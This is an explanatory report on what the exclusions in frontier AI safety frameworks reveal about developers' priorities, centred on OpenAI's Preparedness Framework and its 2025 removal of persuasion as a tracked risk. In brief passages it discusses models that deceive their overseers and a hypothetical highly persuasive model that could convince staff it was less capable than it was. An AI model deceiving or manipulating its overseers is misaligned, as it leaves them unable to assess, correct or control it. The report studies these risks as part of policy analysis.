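# What exclusions in AI developers' safety policies reveal about their priorities

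## The policies and the ways they exclude things

Developers of advanced AI models publish safety policies that set out which dangers they test their models for, how capable a model must become before stronger protections apply, and what customers may not do with it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have such policies, and all of the policies have exclusions. An exclusion is anything a policy leaves outside its requirements, such as a danger the company does not test for or a customer exempt from the usual rules. Developers give reasons for some exclusions and say nothing about others. Critics read both kinds as signs of what a company puts first when safety and business conflict.

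### Three kinds of document

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards. Companies give it different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, Meta a Frontier AI Framework, and xAI a Risk Management Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy.

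The frameworks cover disasters and leave lesser harms to other documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as risk on the scale of a threat to human existence or the breakdown of global systems.

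Unlike the framework, which binds the company, a usage policy sets rules for how customers may use a developer's models, and customers who break them may lose access. Usage policies also cover much less severe harms. Anthropic says it handles concerns short of catastrophe through its usage policy and its research on social effects. A harm missing from a company's framework may therefore appear in its usage policy, so a reader who checks only one of the two will count too many omissions.

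The newest kind of policy is the compliance framework, which a developer publishes to satisfy a law. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to align its practices with Californian and European requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach, including internal practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic also leaves statutory definitions of catastrophic risk to compliance documents separate from its own safety policy.

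### Origins, the Seoul commitments and the first laws

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed with a trial version in December. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's original policy paired capability levels with the protections each would require. If the company could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause.

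In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments turned this practice into an international promise. Sixteen companies, including all five named above, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, as the British government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asked each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company was not to develop or deploy the model.

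The Seoul text is voluntary, lists no risks and sets no penalties, so each company chose which risks to cover and set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Companies could also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. According to METR, four more companies joined later. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025, and that most risk management remained voluntary even as a few jurisdictions began to write parts of it into law.

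California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then in September 2025 signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The statute defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for breaches, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

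Companies may sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The European Commission enforces the act, and since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

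### How a framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful example because it spells out every step. Version 2 dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework.

The process begins with a choice of risk categories. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could lead to harm that meets five criteria:

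- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to the harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe.
- Nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The damage would be immediate or beyond remedy.

Three categories passed in version 2: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. OpenAI put some other dangers, such as nuclear and radiological weapons, on a second list of "Research Categories". It promises to study these further but sets no thresholds for them.

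OpenAI then runs automated tests on every covered model, and may add slower studies with outside experts or laboratory work. For biological weapons, the tests follow the process from the first idea to the release of an agent, and cover practical matters such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders.

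The group then compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to the right equipment, it can engineer or synthesize a biological threat from start to finish without human help. The group weighs all the available evidence, not only the test results, when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

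A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI might guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, or limiting access to trusted customers. If the model could itself cause harm, OpenAI might restrict its permissions or require human approval of its actions. A Safeguards Report describes these measures and estimates the remaining risk.

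OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. Leadership can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The steps were seriously tested in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Version 2 of the framework called for OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced narrower measures: stricter security controls, monitoring of all Astra's agentic work, and a pause on internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. *Path to Astra* reported that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra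 met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The episode is good evidence that a threshold can lead a developer to take burdensome measures. It also indicates how much room for judgement remains when a model may have reached one.

Other developers vary the pattern. Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", as quoted by METR, mark the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and xAI relies more on numerical test scores. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, arguing that the dangers of its models are acceptable given their benefits. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

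### Kinds of exclusion

Safety frameworks are narrow partly by design. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) defends this on the ground that frameworks apply extra scrutiny to a few extreme risks, while ordinary risk management handles the rest. A risk meets its criteria for inclusion if AI adds to the risk beyond existing tools, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it would strike quickly or irreversibly. The Forum is an industry body whose members write these frameworks, so it has an interest in defending them. Its reasoning is still sound as far as it goes, because a policy that applied its most demanding tests to every possible harm would be hard to carry out.

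Exclusions can enter at every step of the process, and through the usage policy as well. All the examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of exclusion | Where it enters | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Risks not tracked | Risk category | A developer tests for help with nerve agents but not for help with mass fraud. |
| Thresholds set high | Capability threshold | Stronger safeguards apply only once a model can design a new virus with no human help. |
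| Models not covered | Evaluation | Only flagship models need testing, so a cheaper model with nearly the same abilities goes out without it. |
| Attackers not covered | Safeguards | Security must keep out criminal gangs but need not keep out a foreign intelligence service. |
| Exceptions for certain customers | Usage policy | No customer may use the model to track individuals, except police forces under contract. |
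| Competitor clauses | Safeguards and decision | The company will hold back a risky model unless a rival has already released a similar one. |
| Leadership discretion to override | Decision | The safety team advises delay, and the chief executive may release the model anyway. |

The exception for the police is a carve-out, an explicit exception to a rule for a named actor, use or situation. A scope limit is a boundary on which models, risks, attackers or stages of use a policy covers. One important scope limit concerns internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model. A rule that takes effect at public release does not cover a model that only the company's staff can use.

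Competitor clauses come from a disagreement about what to measure risk against. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can judge its models against a fixed historical standard, or it can consider only the risk a model adds to what other companies have already released. A fixed standard may put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals continue with weaker safeguards. If developers consider only added risk, the accepted level of danger can rise a little with every release, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep".

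Some of these exclusions are much easier to find than others. A carve-out is written into the policy, but a reader can notice an untracked risk only by comparing policies, as METR did for all twelve companies. Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) along with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. High thresholds are even harder for an outsider to judge. The wording is public, but measuring how far a model is below the threshold depends on tests that the developer runs, often on a version of the model that nobody else can use.

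Laws contain exclusions too. California's SB 53 leaves lawful federal government activity and information that is already public in similar form out of its definition of catastrophic risk. Its revenue and computing thresholds exempt smaller developers from most of its duties, because the legislature wanted to spare them the burden.

A developer is more likely to explain why it dropped a risk from its policy than why it never included one, because it may have to justify changes to the policy. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are supposed to explain how they chose their thresholds and give public reasons when their approach changes. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its compliance framework to publish a justification within 30 days. Neither requires a company to explain why it never listed a risk.

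## How an exclusion can be evidence of a priority

When a developer leaves out a risk without explanation, critics often infer a motive from the omission. Economists have reasoned similarly about shoppers since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed studying preferences through choices alone, an approach that became known as revealed preference. By analogy, a developer's revealed priority is what it puts first when its aims conflict, inferred from its choices rather than its statements.

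### What a choice can reveal

*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states the principle that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have bought another for the same money or less reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Any behaviour would fit this principle alone, so Samuelson also required consistency. If the shopper picks basket A when she can afford B, she should not pick B on another day when she can afford A.

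Suppose a loaf costs $1 and a cheese $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two loaves and four cheeses when four loaves and two cheeses would cost only $8. The next day the prices swap, and she spends $10 on four loaves and two cheeses, although the first day's basket would now cost $8. No stable preference explains both purchases. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson recalled how he came to see that two such observations could refute the hypothesis that a consumer is maximising anything.

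Inferring a shopper's preferences from a purchase requires knowing what else the shopper could have bought. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes the simplest model of rational choice, in which constraints rule out some alternatives and people take whatever they rank highest among the rest. An economist can work out a shopper's constraints from prices and a budget. An outsider studying a safety policy sees the published text, but seldom the rejected drafts and almost never what each would have cost to implement. A company may leave out a risk because it rejected a good test for that risk or because no test was available.

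The chooser's beliefs also matter. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) discusses the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would predict her later choices badly. Models of consumer choice usually avoid this problem by assuming that buyers know everything relevant about the goods, but that is a poor assumption about AI risk. A developer may leave a danger out of its policy because its staff think it is unlikely. The omission is then weak evidence of how much they would give up to prevent the harm, even if their forecast is wrong.

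A choice can also depend on what other options are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange, though she likes apples equally in both cases. Similarly, a developer might refuse to be the only company that tests for some risk, then adopt the test once its rivals have, even though it cares about the risk no more than before.

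Companies fit the theory worse than individual shoppers do, because many people make a company's choices. The same problem arises with households. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that data frequently contradict models of the household as a single agent, and that economists have turned to models in which family members bargain. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, revives an argument by the organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". They see a firm as a coalition whose leaders often hold it together with promises about policy. Gibbons's example is a business school dean who wins a majority of the faculty by promising to build up some fields at the expense of others. A clause in a safety framework could have a similar origin. The safety team might get a threshold and the product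 team an exception, producing a text that matches nobody's priorities.

This objection has limits. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, argues that the US Congress has no collective intention because it lacks a corporation's structure of delegation. When a company names the person who decides, as OpenAI names its chief executive, it is more reasonable to treat the final text as that person's choice among the available drafts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a view that institutions have no mental states but may still behave as if they chose from a ranking. That is enough for a revealed priority, which is a pattern in what a company has done and is useful if it helps predict what the company will do next.

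### Talk and costly signals

Companies also describe their own priorities, and economists have a theory of how far to believe them. A statement is cheap talk if it is as easy and safe for the speaker to make when it is false as when it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can carry information, and carries more when the speaker and the listener want similar things.

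In a small version of their model, a company knows how dangerous its new system is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger, and the company wants them 0.1 looser. The regulator would not believe an exact figure, because it would expect the company to shade it downwards. The company can credibly choose only between two words, "low" for any danger up to 0.7 and "high" above that. The regulator understands this and responds to "low" with restrictions of 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the company would like 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either word. If it wanted restrictions looser by 0.25 or more, the regulator could learn nothing from what it said.

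The reason a developer gives for an exclusion is mostly talk of this kind. It deserves some weight because developers and the public both want to avoid disasters, but it is likely to be vaguer and more flattering than the truth.

Actions can be more informative. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explained how, using education as an example. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see her education. In the version in Spence's later chapter, *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, a year of education costs one group of workers less than another, in money and mental strain. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $100,000 and costs productive workers $60,000 and less productive workers $140,000. Only productive workers will study, so employers can identify them by their degrees, even if they learned nothing. If the degree cost less productive workers $80,000,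 everyone would study and employers could not tell the groups apart. A costly signal therefore works only when the gain exceeds the cost for one group but not for the other.

A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of an AI developer's priorities because a developer with other priorities would be unlikely to bear its cost. Delaying a lucrative release may qualify, though not if a law required the delay or the model was unfinished anyway. Most exclusions are not costly signals, because leaving a risk out of a framework saves the developer tests, staff time and possible delays, which almost any company would welcome. An exclusion alone is therefore weak evidence of priorities. Restrictions that turn away paying customers are stronger evidence, because the developer gives up revenue to keep them.

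### Weighing an exclusion in odds

Samuelson complained in his lecture that economists argued over whether corporations maximise profits without asking what difference it would make to anything observable. The same question is useful in arguments about safety policies. An exclusion is evidence of a priority only to the extent that it is more likely under one set of priorities than under another. If developers that put safety first would write the same exclusion as often as developers that put revenue first, then however bad it looks, it is not evidence for either priority.

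Probability theory turns this into arithmetic. A reader begins with odds, such as 1:1 if she has no idea whether the company puts revenue or safety first. For each clue she estimates how likely it would be if revenue came first and how likely if safety came first, divides one by the other, and multiplies her odds by the result:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if revenue comes first ÷ chance if safety comes first)

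In this invented example, a developer drops a risk from its framework a few days before releasing a model, then publishes a change log explaining why. All the percentages are guesses, and each row is conditional on the rows above it.

| Clue | Chance if revenue comes first | Chance if safety comes first | Multiply by | Odds of revenue first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1:1 |
| The developer drops the risk | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5:1 |
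| It does so days before a release | 40% | 10% | 4 | 6:1 |
| It publishes a change log with reasons | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 3:1 |

Odds of 3:1 are a probability of 75%. The exclusion itself contributed little, and most of the movement came from the date.

The result is only as reliable as the guesses. If the timing multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 4, the answer falls to 60%. A reader who trusted the company from the start and began at 1:3 would end at 50%. Small disagreements also add up. Someone who chose multipliers of 1.2, 2 and 0.4 would finish at 49%, while someone who chose 2, 6 and 0.7 would finish at 89%, and both could defend their numbers. The exercise is useful mainly because it forces a critic to fill in the column for a company that puts safety first, which an angry reader tends to leave blank.

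It also requires a critic who counts a change made just before a release against a developer to give some credit for one made at a quiet time. If 40% of revenue-first developers and 10% of safety-first developers would make such a change just before a release, then 60% and 90% would make it at a quiet time. A change at a quiet time should therefore multiply the odds that the developer is revenue-first by 60/90, or about 0.67. With the other clues unchanged, the reader would end at odds of 1:2, a probability of 33%.

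The easiest mistake is to treat correlated clues as independent. Suppose a newspaper reports that the developer also cut its safety tests short, and that on its own this would multiply the odds by 3. Multiplying again would take the reader from 3:1 to 9:1, or 90%. But a hurried launch could explain both the late policy change and the short tests, so a reader who knows about one should already partly expect the other. She has to estimate how likely short tests are given that the policy changed days before a release. If the probability is 75% for a revenue-first developer and 60% for a safety-first one, the multiplier is only 1.25, and the odds rise to 3.75:1, or 79%. For the same reason, further articles about the same rushed launch may add little evidence to the first.

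The choice between "revenue first" and "safety first" is crude, because a company might accept long delays to prevent a biological attack but almost none to prevent fraud. It is better to estimate the odds that the company would put safety first in each conflict separately.

### Rival explanations

A risk might be missing from a policy for at least five other reasons. Each makes it more likely that a developer that puts safety first would have written the same text, which moves the multiplier closer to 1.

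A developer may exclude a risk because it is impossible to measure. A safety team can't enforce a threshold without a test, and OpenAI's framework makes measurability a condition for tracking a capability. This explanation is weaker if competitors already measure the risk, or if the developer used to measure it, as OpenAI did with persuasion before dropping it from the tracked list.

Another document may cover the excluded risk, and readers can check whether one does, but it may not impose the same requirements. For example, a usage policy that forbids customers to run scams does not require the company to find out how good its model is at running them.

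A lawyer may have cut the promise so that nobody could sue the company for breaking it. If so, we would expect the company to keep doing what it had promised. This explanation only partly defends the company, because avoiding lawsuits also protects its revenue.

Competition may have forced a developer to make an exclusion. A developer that would go bankrupt if it spent six months on tests has no real choice about them, but one that would only lose some market share does, so its decision is evidence of its priorities. Companies have reason to describe lost market share as ruin, and outsiders who cannot see their accounts will struggle to correct them.

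Finally, the drafting may have been careless. Careless drafters make some mistakes that burden their own company as well as some that favor it, and they can be expected to fix a gap once somebody points it out. An omission that remains after public criticism and several later revisions is hard to explain as an oversight.

### Four checks

Outsiders can test these explanations in four ways: by examining the stated rationale, the commercial incentive, the revision history and the developer's conduct.

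The stated rationale is the reason a developer gives for an exclusion. It is weak evidence on its own, because a developer can usually give whatever reason it likes, but readers can check whether the developer applies it consistently, much as Samuelson proposed checking whether shoppers' choices were consistent. If a developer drops one risk because it is hard to measure but keeps another whose tests are just as crude, measurability was not the whole reason. If it applies the same criterion even where doing so is burdensome, the rationale becomes much more believable.

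A reader can judge the commercial incentive by asking what the developer would have lost by including the risk. Testing always costs money, so nearly every exclusion comes with some incentive, and showing that one existed proves very little. The check is more useful when the gain from the exclusion is large and specific, such as a contract that the missing rule would have blocked. It can also rule out a commercial motive if the exclusion saved the developer almost nothing.

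Examining a policy's revision history means comparing its versions and their dates. A deletion is usually more informative than a gap that was always there, because somebody had to decide to make it. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether a statute's drafting history shows what the legislature intended. The legal scholar Lawrence Solan sets out the objections that the history often conflicts, that people may plant material in it to influence judges later, and that it does not represent every member's views. The same objections apply to a developer's change log, which the developer writes for publication, though the dates in it are harder to misrepresent than the reasons.

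Conduct is what the developer did when the exclusion came to matter. The developer may have kept testing for the dropped risk, or it may have released a model that the old rule would have held back. Conduct often costs money, so it can be a costly signal, whereas a published reason cannot. But it comes late, and outsiders see only part of it. It can also be ambiguous. For example, OpenAI's admirers and its critics can both cite its response to Astra.

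Because the checks overlap, a reader should not count a large incentive and a suspicious date as two separate clues if both come from the same product launch.

### A close reading of OpenAI's framework

A reader has to know what a policy commits the company to before weighing what it excludes. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) tried to determine this for the April 2025 version of the framework. They used affordance theory, which began in psychology and studies what actions an object makes possible, and for whom. They give the example of a football, which makes a game possible only if somebody finds it, can play, and lives among others who want to play.

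They treated the policy as an object of this kind and graded what it does for OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee. The grades rise from "allows", which leaves a matter open, through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands", which they reserve for requirements that nobody can work around. "Refuses" is as strong as "demands" and describes actions that the object rules out.

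Researchers compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from the research literature in 24 categories, to see which risks it covers. The framework did not prioritise 21 of the 24 categories for evaluation. It requested some research on three of those 21, including AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and only allowed evaluation of the other 18. It covered the remaining three categories only partly. For example, it requested tests of whether AI could help with biological and chemical weapons, but not with lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

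The figure of 21 is weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because a developer that cared only about safety might also have left most of the repository's categories to other policies. They include environmental harm, unequal performance across social groups and the welfare of AI systems, which a framework for sudden disasters was unlikely to track. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI calls the framework one part of a larger "safety stack", and that the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucination, deception and other problems outside the framework. They reply that the framework gives no guidelines on safeguards for risks it does not prioritise. Their objection to OpenAI's criteria is stronger, because a capability can cause severe harm without being measurable, new or quick to act. The criteria may therefore exclude real disasters along with lesser harms.

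They also found that the framework "encourages" the release of models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI deleted that level, saying it had played no operational part in its preparedness work. OpenAI had already released o1, an earlier model, with Medium ratings for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. "Allows" seems the fairer grade, because deleting a label that triggered no safeguards removes a warning but does not encourage a release.

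The finding about the chief executive is more substantial. The chief executive (or a delegate) can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without it, appoints its members and chair, and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework allows one person to bypass risk evaluations and release a dangerous model. They give little weight to the board's power to reverse such decisions, because the board failed when it tried to hold the chief executive to account in 2023. They also say that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee, citing OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its creation, but he left the committee in September 2024, months before this version of the framework appeared.

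The override is weak evidence of priorities because chief executives make the final decision at most companies, including cautious ones. The wording is a little more revealing. OpenAI's policy adds "for the avoidance of doubt" that the safety group cannot "filibuster", and it asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Somebody evidently worried that safety reviews would hold up releases. A developer that put safety first might share that worry, but it would have less reason to write it into the policy.

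Readers cannot tell from the text how the company uses these powers, including how often, if ever, the chief executive has exercised the override. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single framework and did not systematically examine its regulatory or political setting. Without other companies' frameworks for comparison, their grades cannot show whether OpenAI's choices were unusual.

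The paper's claim that OpenAI's framework "demands" no evaluation at all results more from how the paper defines the word than from what OpenAI wrote. It argues that the document is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which people can ignore, but that is true of every voluntary policy. Even a company willing to give up all its revenue to prevent a single death could not write a policy that "demanded" anything in this sense. The paper also applies the standard inconsistently, since it says that the framework "refuses" any attempt to block the leadership's decisions, which a file that people can ignore could not do either.

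A promise is harder to ignore when someone outside the company can punish a breach, as California's Attorney General can under SB 53. The same sentence would therefore bind OpenAI more tightly in its compliance framework than in its Preparedness Framework.

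## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risks

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four risks in its original safety framework. Outsiders can check this exclusion more closely than most because OpenAI gave reasons for it, both versions of the framework are public, and part of the risk reappeared a year later in a document OpenAI wrote for regulators.

### The 2023 category

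OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI described these as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The persuasion category covered a model's ability to change what people believe or do, and included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access).

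OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally scarce because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long private conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. The framework therefore graded models by the human persuaders they could match. A model rated Low was as convincing as a low-quality article, and one rated Medium matched an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random person. At High, a model would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI left undefined, and could dramatically affect elections. At Critical, it could get almost anyone to act against their own natural interest, which OpenAI called a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

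Under these ratings, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could not develop it further if it still scored Critical. The company admitted that its thresholds were speculative. But according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently written that he expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence.

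### Applying the five criteria

The revised framework of April 2025 tracks a capability only if its risk meets all five of the criteria listed earlier: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A risk is net new if nobody could have caused the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. OpenAI credited Meta's framework as a partial source for the criteria. It stated that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which ones they fail. The table gives this report's assessment for political persuasion and for emotional reliance, in which people come to depend on a chatbot in a way that damages their lives.

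| Criterion | Political persuasion | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes. OpenAI itself described a path through elections in 2023. | Passes for individuals, since a vulnerable user may come to serious harm. |
| Measurable | Doubtful. Experiments can measure changes of opinion, but these may not track political damage. | Doubtful. Much of the harm develops over months of use, after the tests are over. |
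| Severe | Doubtful. A manipulated election may cause no deaths or financial losses. | Doubtful. The injuries happen one at a time, though the total could be large. |
| Net new | Probably passes. Propaganda is old, but cheap personal conversations with millions of people are not. | Probably passes, for the same reason. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly fails. Opinions usually shift slowly and can shift back, though an election result may stand for years. | Mostly fails, because reliance builds slowly, though a suicide is irreversible. |

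The severity criterion covers only deaths, injuries and financial losses, so damage to democracy doesn't count unless it causes one of them. But this cannot explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, because its 2023 framework defined catastrophe in almost the same terms and included persuasion.

Severity also depends on how many people use a product. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If reliance on it gravely injured a hypothetical one in 100,000 users, that would be more than 9,000 people, enough to meet the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI may have had single disasters in mind, but its definition does not require the harm to come from one event.

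That leaves the last criterion as the most likely reason for the exclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He conceded that society's ability to deal with a harm after it begins is a good reason to leave it out. But he objected that people might not try to reverse the effects of a very persuasive model, because it would have persuaded them not to.

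OpenAI held AI self-improvement to a looser standard, making it a tracked category of its own in the same revision. It called this risk "potentially irremediable" because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have harmful consequences that are hard to predict. Faster research injures nobody directly, so the harm would come later. The same could be true of a persuasive model, for example if it won over the people who supervise it. If potentially irremediable harm is enough reason to track self-improvement, it is hard to see why it is not enough for the most extreme forms of persuasion.

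OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is also inconsistent with its treatment of persuasion. OpenAI explained that nobody can fully study nuclear risks outside a classified setting, which amounts to saying that it cannot properly measure them. It still included them in its Research Categories, a list of risks that can fail the criteria for tracking but for which OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better tests. A strict reading of the criteria justifies no longer tracking persuasion, but it does not explain why persuasion is also missing from the Research Categories.

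Parts of the old category survived. One Research Category, long-range autonomy, covers social engineering by a model that carries out an attack on its own, and another covers models that deceive their overseers. OpenAI thus kept the forms of manipulation that would help a model attack a target or escape control, and dropped mass political influence. The division is so neat that it was probably deliberate.

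### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will address persuasion through three other measures: the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. As examples of its contribution, OpenAI cites its work with C2PA, a group that develops standards for showing where media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject.

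There is a good case for this approach, because a test before release cannot tell whether a paragraph will be used for honest advocacy or in a covert campaign. An investigator can identify a covert campaign after release by finding hundreds of fake accounts posting the same paragraph. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted an anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI who thought it was reasonable to address persuasion through the company's terms of service. The researcher said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with weapons or cyberattacks.

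Persuasion can also do good. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A threshold based only on persuasive ability would restrict both. This argument has limits, because OpenAI tracks biological capabilities even though they also help to find cures.

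Mowshowitz, who disliked OpenAI's choice, noted that other developers' frameworks had no persuasion category either. Goldman and Kahn reported that the latest draft of the EU's Code of Practice had made tests for disinformation risks voluntary. Competition and regulation both made it easier for OpenAI to drop the category, whatever its priorities were.

The critics' best argument concerns the old Critical level. Mowshowitz accepts that other teams and society at large should deal with Medium risks, but a model at the Critical level could convince people of almost anything, including that it was not at that level. Labeling its messages as machine-written would help little, and a ban on political campaigning would not stop it from manipulating OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's 2023 policy was to stop developing such a model, but the 2025 version has no equivalent rule for persuasion.

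OpenAI did not argue that such a model is unlikely to exist, though that would have been a reasonable defence. In its stated rationale, the company explains how it will handle the lower levels of the old scale but does not mention the top one.

OpenAI's conduct offers some support for the claim that other safeguards can work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. Several leading models could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them, more than half a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework.

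### The commercial interest

OpenAI profits when people like ChatGPT and keep coming back. A model that people trust and find engaging is likely to be better at changing their minds, and some users will rely on it too much. A strict threshold for persuasion could therefore have restricted qualities that make the product attractive.

Tracking persuasion could also have delayed a release. OpenAI had rated o1 Medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked its release. It published the revised framework right before releasing a stronger model, o3. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply "chasing revenues".

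Neither offered evidence that revenue drove the decision, and no internal document or participant's account has linked the two. The timing is also less informative than it looks, because the same revision changed much of the framework. The launch of o3 may explain the date of the revision but not its treatment of persuasion. There is no public sign that o3 would have reached High under the old scale.

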